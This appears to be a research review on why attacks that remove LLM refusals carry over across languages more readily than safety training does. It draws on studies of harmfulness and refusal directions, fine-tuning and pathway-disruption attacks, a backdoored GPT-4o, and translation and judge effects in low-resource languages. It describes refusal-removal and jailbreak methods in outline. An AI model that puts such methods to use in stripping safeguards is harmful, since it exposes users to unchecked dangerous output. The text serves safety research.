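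Suppose a model recognises 98% of harmful requests in English and 30% in Yoruba, and declines 98% of those it recognises in either language. It then refuses 96% of harmful requests in English and 29% in Yoruba. If an attack makes the model decline only 2% of the harmful requests it recognises, its refusal rate falls to about 2% in English and 0.6% in Yoruba. Training that instead raises recognition in English to 100% leaves the refusal rate in Yoruba at 29%.

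There is good evidence from English prompts that the two steps are separate. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It compared each model's internal activity at the last token of the request with its activity after the fixed markers that the chat format adds to the end. At the end of the request, harmful requests that a model wrongly answered resembled harmful requests it refused. After the markers, they resembled harmless requests it answered. Harmless requests that a model wrongly refused showed the opposite pattern. The activity therefore reflected harmfulness at the end of the request and refusal after the markers.

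The researchers then calculated a direction at each position and tested its effect. After giving the model a harmless request, they asked it whether the request could cause harm, and it had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Pushing the activity along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", which suggests that this direction produces refusals without changing the model's assessment of harm.

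Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful examples. The models began to answer harmful requests they had not seen in training, but the harmfulness signal barely changed. This fits the idea that removal attacks leave recognition intact. But the paper reports similar results for the refusal signal. If that signal also survived, the attack must have affected a later stage, such as how the model turns the signal into a reply, and the division into two steps would be incomplete.

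The claim that recognition is weaker outside English is less certain. Oppong and colleagues found little of the English difference between harmful and harmless requests in four African languages, but they describe this evidence as correlational. They see the main problem as a failure to connect harmful requests with refusal. In one example, Mistral answered a harmful request in coherent, grammatical Swahili, so poor Swahili can't easily explain why it didn't refuse.

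The paper's own check on behaviour doesn't closely match its internal measurements. It measured how likely the models were to produce standard refusal phrases. For the direct translations, the average probability was 3.57% in Hausa and 0.22% in Swahili, even though Hausa retained almost none of the English difference and Swahili retained the most in Llama. The results by language include no English figure, so it is unclear how low these probabilities are. A model may also refuse in words that aren't on the list.

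*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) presents the strongest evidence that lower refusal rates in some languages are not simply a failure to recognize harmful requests. The study tested Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B in 23 languages, and the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages but 43.9% in low-resource ones. Yet a direction in the models' internal representations, calculated from ten high-resource languages, still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the other languages. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher on this direction than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

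However, harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages. Suppose a model refuses when the score is above 10, and harmful prompts average 14 in English and 8 in Khmer, while harmless ones average 4 and 2. The model then distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts in both languages but usually refuses harmful ones only in English.

To correct for this, Aziz and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity, using data from high-resource languages plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each low-resource language. They added the harmfulness direction when the classifier classified a prompt as harmful and removed it otherwise. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose from 9.8% to 12.7%.

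The classifier had mislabeled as harmless 94% of the harmful requests that Gemma still answered. For Qwen, it had correctly identified 68% of such requests as harmful, but the model answered them even with the direction added. Gemma's main remaining problem may therefore be recognizing harmful requests, while Qwen's may be refusing them, although the researchers' classifier may not make the same errors as the models.

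The separation between harmful and harmless prompts that Aziz and colleagues measured may also partly reflect subject matter. They extended Wang and colleagues' dataset, whose harmless prompts come from a general collection of instructions, so a direction could separate questions about weapons from questions about cooking without representing harm. *Minionese* is a stricter test because it pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless one that has the same sentence structure. Classifiers still separated the pairs well in languages such as Turkish and Hindi, but their accuracy fell close to chance in the later layers for Yoruba and Zulu. Weak recognition of harm therefore remains a plausible explanation for the languages with the least data.

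Languages may not fully share the mechanism for refusing either. In Sarvam-30B, each token passes through a few of 128 small networks called experts. For each language, Kompella and Mahajan identified the ten experts whose use was most closely related to harm. English shared five to seven of these with each Indian language around the middle of the model, but at most two by the last layer. In this model, the languages share the detection of harm but differ in how they produce a refusal, the reverse of the original explanation.

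Even so, the researchers could restore refusals by strengthening the shared signal. When they added the harmfulness direction at every step of the reply, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered in Indian languages, but only 4% of harmless requests. They studied only this model in such depth.

The best explanation for these results is that many languages share a signal for harm, but in some languages it is too weak to trigger refusal reliably. An attack that blocks the signal or its effect can work in all these languages, while training that improves how a model uses the signal in English may leave it too weak in others.

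### Breaking a shared part is easier than using it selectively

Protection has to work for every harmful request in every language, but an attack may only need to damage one part that the languages share. Miao and colleagues found some evidence for this in Qwen3-8B. Disrupting the safety pathways that the languages share raised the attack success rate on translated AdvBench requests to 92%. Disrupting all of each language's safety pathways raised it only to 83%, even though the shared pathways are a small subset of these, so much of the damage can come from the shared part. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, disrupting the full set did more damage (60%, compared with 53% for the shared pathways).

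A part of the model that languages share can also spread protection. Training the safety pathways, which contain less than 1% of the weights, made the models safer in other languages, though the training data included translations. An attack also may not need to break one particular part, because fine-tuning attacks still worked after researchers froze the weights that five languages shared.

A more important difference may be that protection has to be selective. A protected model must refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones, so it has to tell them apart in each language. A removal attack succeeds if the model stops refusing altogether.

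This would explain why some kinds of protection carry over very well. Wang and colleagues added the English refusal direction, which works in many languages but can also stop a model from answering harmless requests. Training against toxic text doesn't require a model to judge what a user wants. The backdoored GPT-4o had to be selective, but it only had to detect a particular trigger, which is probably much easier than recognising every kind of harm.

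On this account, removal carries over readily because it is indiscriminate, not because harmful changes spread more easily than beneficial ones. None of these teams designed their experiments to test this. A fairly direct test would be to compare selective and indiscriminate refusal training on the same model.

### How much protection there was to remove

Removal may seem to carry over more readily than protection partly because researchers have demonstrated it in easier languages. A removal attack can show a large effect only in a language where the model already refuses harmful requests, such as French or German. Safety training has the most room to show an effect where the model refuses few harmful requests, but in languages such as Hausa, even training in the language itself has barely worked.

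High compliance after an attack can also be misleading when the model already answered most harmful requests, as Qwen2.5-14B did in Tajik. Ivanova's normalised effect corrects for this, but the Tajik result then depends on only about 46 requests that the model originally refused.

A refusal also isn't always a sign of protection. In Aziz and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-7B refused 43.5% of harmful requests in Yoruba, but also 39.8% of harmless ones. In Amharic, it refused slightly more harmless requests than harmful ones. Removing all these refusals would look like a large loss of safety in Yoruba, even though the model had barely distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

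Starting rates can't fully explain why removal carries over more readily than protection. Llama 2 had plenty of room to improve in French and Chinese before the English safety training, and its chat version had plenty of refusals to lose before the English attack. Only the attack had a large effect in both languages.

### Translation, judges and useless answers

Machine translation can change how a model responds even when the subject of a request stays the same. *Minionese* translated English prompts into another language, back into English, and into the other language again. Aya-Expanse-8B did not refuse 14% of harmful prompts in Korean after ordinary translation and 51% after the extra steps. For Llama-3.1-8B in Hindi, the share rose from 15% to 48%. The researchers suggest that the new wording makes harm harder for the model to detect. Repeated translation may also have made some requests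 less harmful, in which case answering them would not be a safety failure.

The choice of judge can matter almost as much. Wang and colleagues and Aziz and colleagues tested the same three models in Yoruba with test sets of 572 harmful requests, the second of which came from an extension of the first team's dataset. The first team translated the replies into English for WildGuard to classify, and the second used GPT-4o-mini:

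| Model | Refusals in Yoruba, WildGuard | Refusals in Yoruba, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.1% | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.0% | 43.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 43.4% | 66.6% |

Differences in how the teams ran the models may explain part of the gap, but the judges probably explain much of it. One judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with people on 92.5% of 600 replies, and it more often labelled a reply a refusal when it wasn't one than missed a real refusal. Judges may also be less accurate about harmful answers than about refusals. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) reports that, in a check of 185 replies, an automatic judge agreed with people less well on unsafe compliance than on refusal.

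Many replies are neither refusals nor useful harmful answers. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports that four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters identified the aim of 99.2% of English requests, but only 10.0% to 48.4% of those in four lower-resource languages. In English, 70.1% of their harmless replies were refusals, compared with 23.3% to 60.8% in six other languages, where failures to understand or answer were more common.

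Because of these failures, when a model handles a language badly, its compliance rate can exaggerate the danger, while its violation rate can make it look better protected than it is.

Long prompts and replies can also lower harm scores outside English without making a model any more likely to refuse. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), when Llama-3.1-8B didn't refuse a role-play jailbreak, its replies scored 73 out of 100 for harm in English and 51 in other languages. A judge found that 99.7% of the translated prompts kept their intent, so the paper attributes the drop to the model following long role-play instructions less well in those languages. The limit on reply length also cut off more answers outside English, because many scripts need more tokens for the same content.

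Measurements of internal activity don't depend on a judge, but a model's poor handling of a language can still affect them. Oppong and colleagues note that the models split Amharic into many small fragments, which probably distorts the activity before refusal begins. Native speakers who read the replies found corrupted Amharic script and, in one model's Twi output, unprompted Bible verses.

### Harms and models that the tests leave out

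Most of the requests in these experiments originated in English, so they don't cover some harms specific to other cultures, such as the advice about toxic local products that GPT-OSS-20B gave in Hausa. Oppong and colleagues also tested a small set of community-written prompts adapted to Ghana, and models tended to be less consistently cautious with these than with the standard prompts. A model could therefore learn to refuse every translated AdvBench request in Twi and still answer harmful requests that a Ghanaian user is more likely to make.

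The experiments also rely heavily on open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, because removing a direction requires access to a model's internal activity. Exceptions include experiments with backdoors in GPT-4o and tests of agents based on Llama-3.1-70B, but neither measures how removing refusal carries over between languages in a leading model.

Larger models may behave differently because they understand more languages well. The other groups of models in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* identified the aim of 60.1% to 94.7% of requests in the same four lower-resource languages. Better understanding could help protection carry over, since a model can recognise harm only in requests it understands. It could also make removal attacks more dangerous, because there would be more refusals to remove in those languages and the model could give more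 useful answers without them.
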